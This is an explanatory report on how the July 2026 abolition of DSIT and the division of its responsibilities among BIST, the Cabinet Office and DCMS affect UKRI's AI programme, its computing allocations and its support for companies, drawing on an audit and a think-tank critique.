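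In March 2026 the auditors reported on research infrastructure. According to UKRI's summary for its Board, they found that UKRI had followed most of their advice since 2016 on how to choose projects. They also found that early cost estimates were too low, that UKRI spent too little on maintaining facilities, and that it had no coherent way to manage them together. These findings matter for AI because UKRI is investing £750 million in digital research infrastructure, including the Edinburgh supercomputer, which is already a year late.

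### The end of DSIT

The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished UKRI's sponsor, DSIT, in July 2026, a week after UKRI published its five-year strategy. He divided DSIT's work among other departments, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out.

| Responsibility | Department since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Science and innovation, including sponsorship of UKRI | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |
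| AI strategy, AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

An AI Taskforce with a prime ministerial adviser now leads the government's overall AI strategy. BIST also took on the unit that examines foreign takeovers for national security risks, which could affect the AI companies UKRI supports.

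UKRI's AI programme included work for DSIT from the start, and DSIT had approved the terms on which UKRI operated. Successor departments normally take over such agreements, so UKRI should not lose money just because DSIT no longer exists. But it is now less clear who should make some decisions. The government's AI for Science Strategy, for example, is both science policy, which is BIST's responsibility, and AI policy, which is the Cabinet Office's.

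Companies face similar uncertainty. The second and third phases of the UK government's *AI Champions* competition for new AI products needed approval from DSIT and the Treasury. BIST has presumably taken over DSIT's role, but a company planning its next two years would want confirmation.

Computing time is another example. DSIT used to decide how to divide the national AI Research Resource between the AI Security Institute and university researchers. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, while BIST is responsible for the researchers' main funder. If the institute and the researchers want the same GPUs in the same month, the two departments have to agree on who gets them, a decision one secretary of state could previously have made.

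The UK government argued that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" and so belong with the departments where they can have the most effect. It expects BIST to support inventions from basic research to large companies, and to have closer links with the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund. Moving AI strategy to the centre of government is intended to speed up the use of AI in public services.

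The Institute for Government, a think tank, however, considered the change a mistake (Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*). Heloise Dunlop, who wrote its response, thought DSIT had been a rare example of a well-planned new department and was just beginning to work well after a difficult start. Reorganisations like this can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity.

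Dunlop also pointed out that the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. She doubted that moving AI to the Cabinet Office would be enough to spread its use, because the digital service had struggled to modernise government when it was based there. Since the change had already happened, she urged Burnham to clarify each department's responsibilities.

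The government's case is strongest on UKRI's support for companies. A spin-out may need a grant from Innovate UK, investment from the British Business Bank and permission to sell shares to a foreign buyer, and BIST now has a part in all three. Dunlop's case is stronger on computing power, safety research and AI in hospitals, which depend on departments cooperating in ways that used to be simpler or unnecessary.

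It is too early to measure the reorganisation's effect on UKRI's AI programme. Some delays, such as the one to the cloud computing contract, began before July, so the reorganisation can't have caused every delay. The risk to the programme is greatest in 2026-27, while UKRI is still planning how to spend most of the money. BIST and the Cabinet Office could reduce this risk by publishing a joint agreement with UKRI on who approves each part of the programme, who pays for it and who settles disputes.
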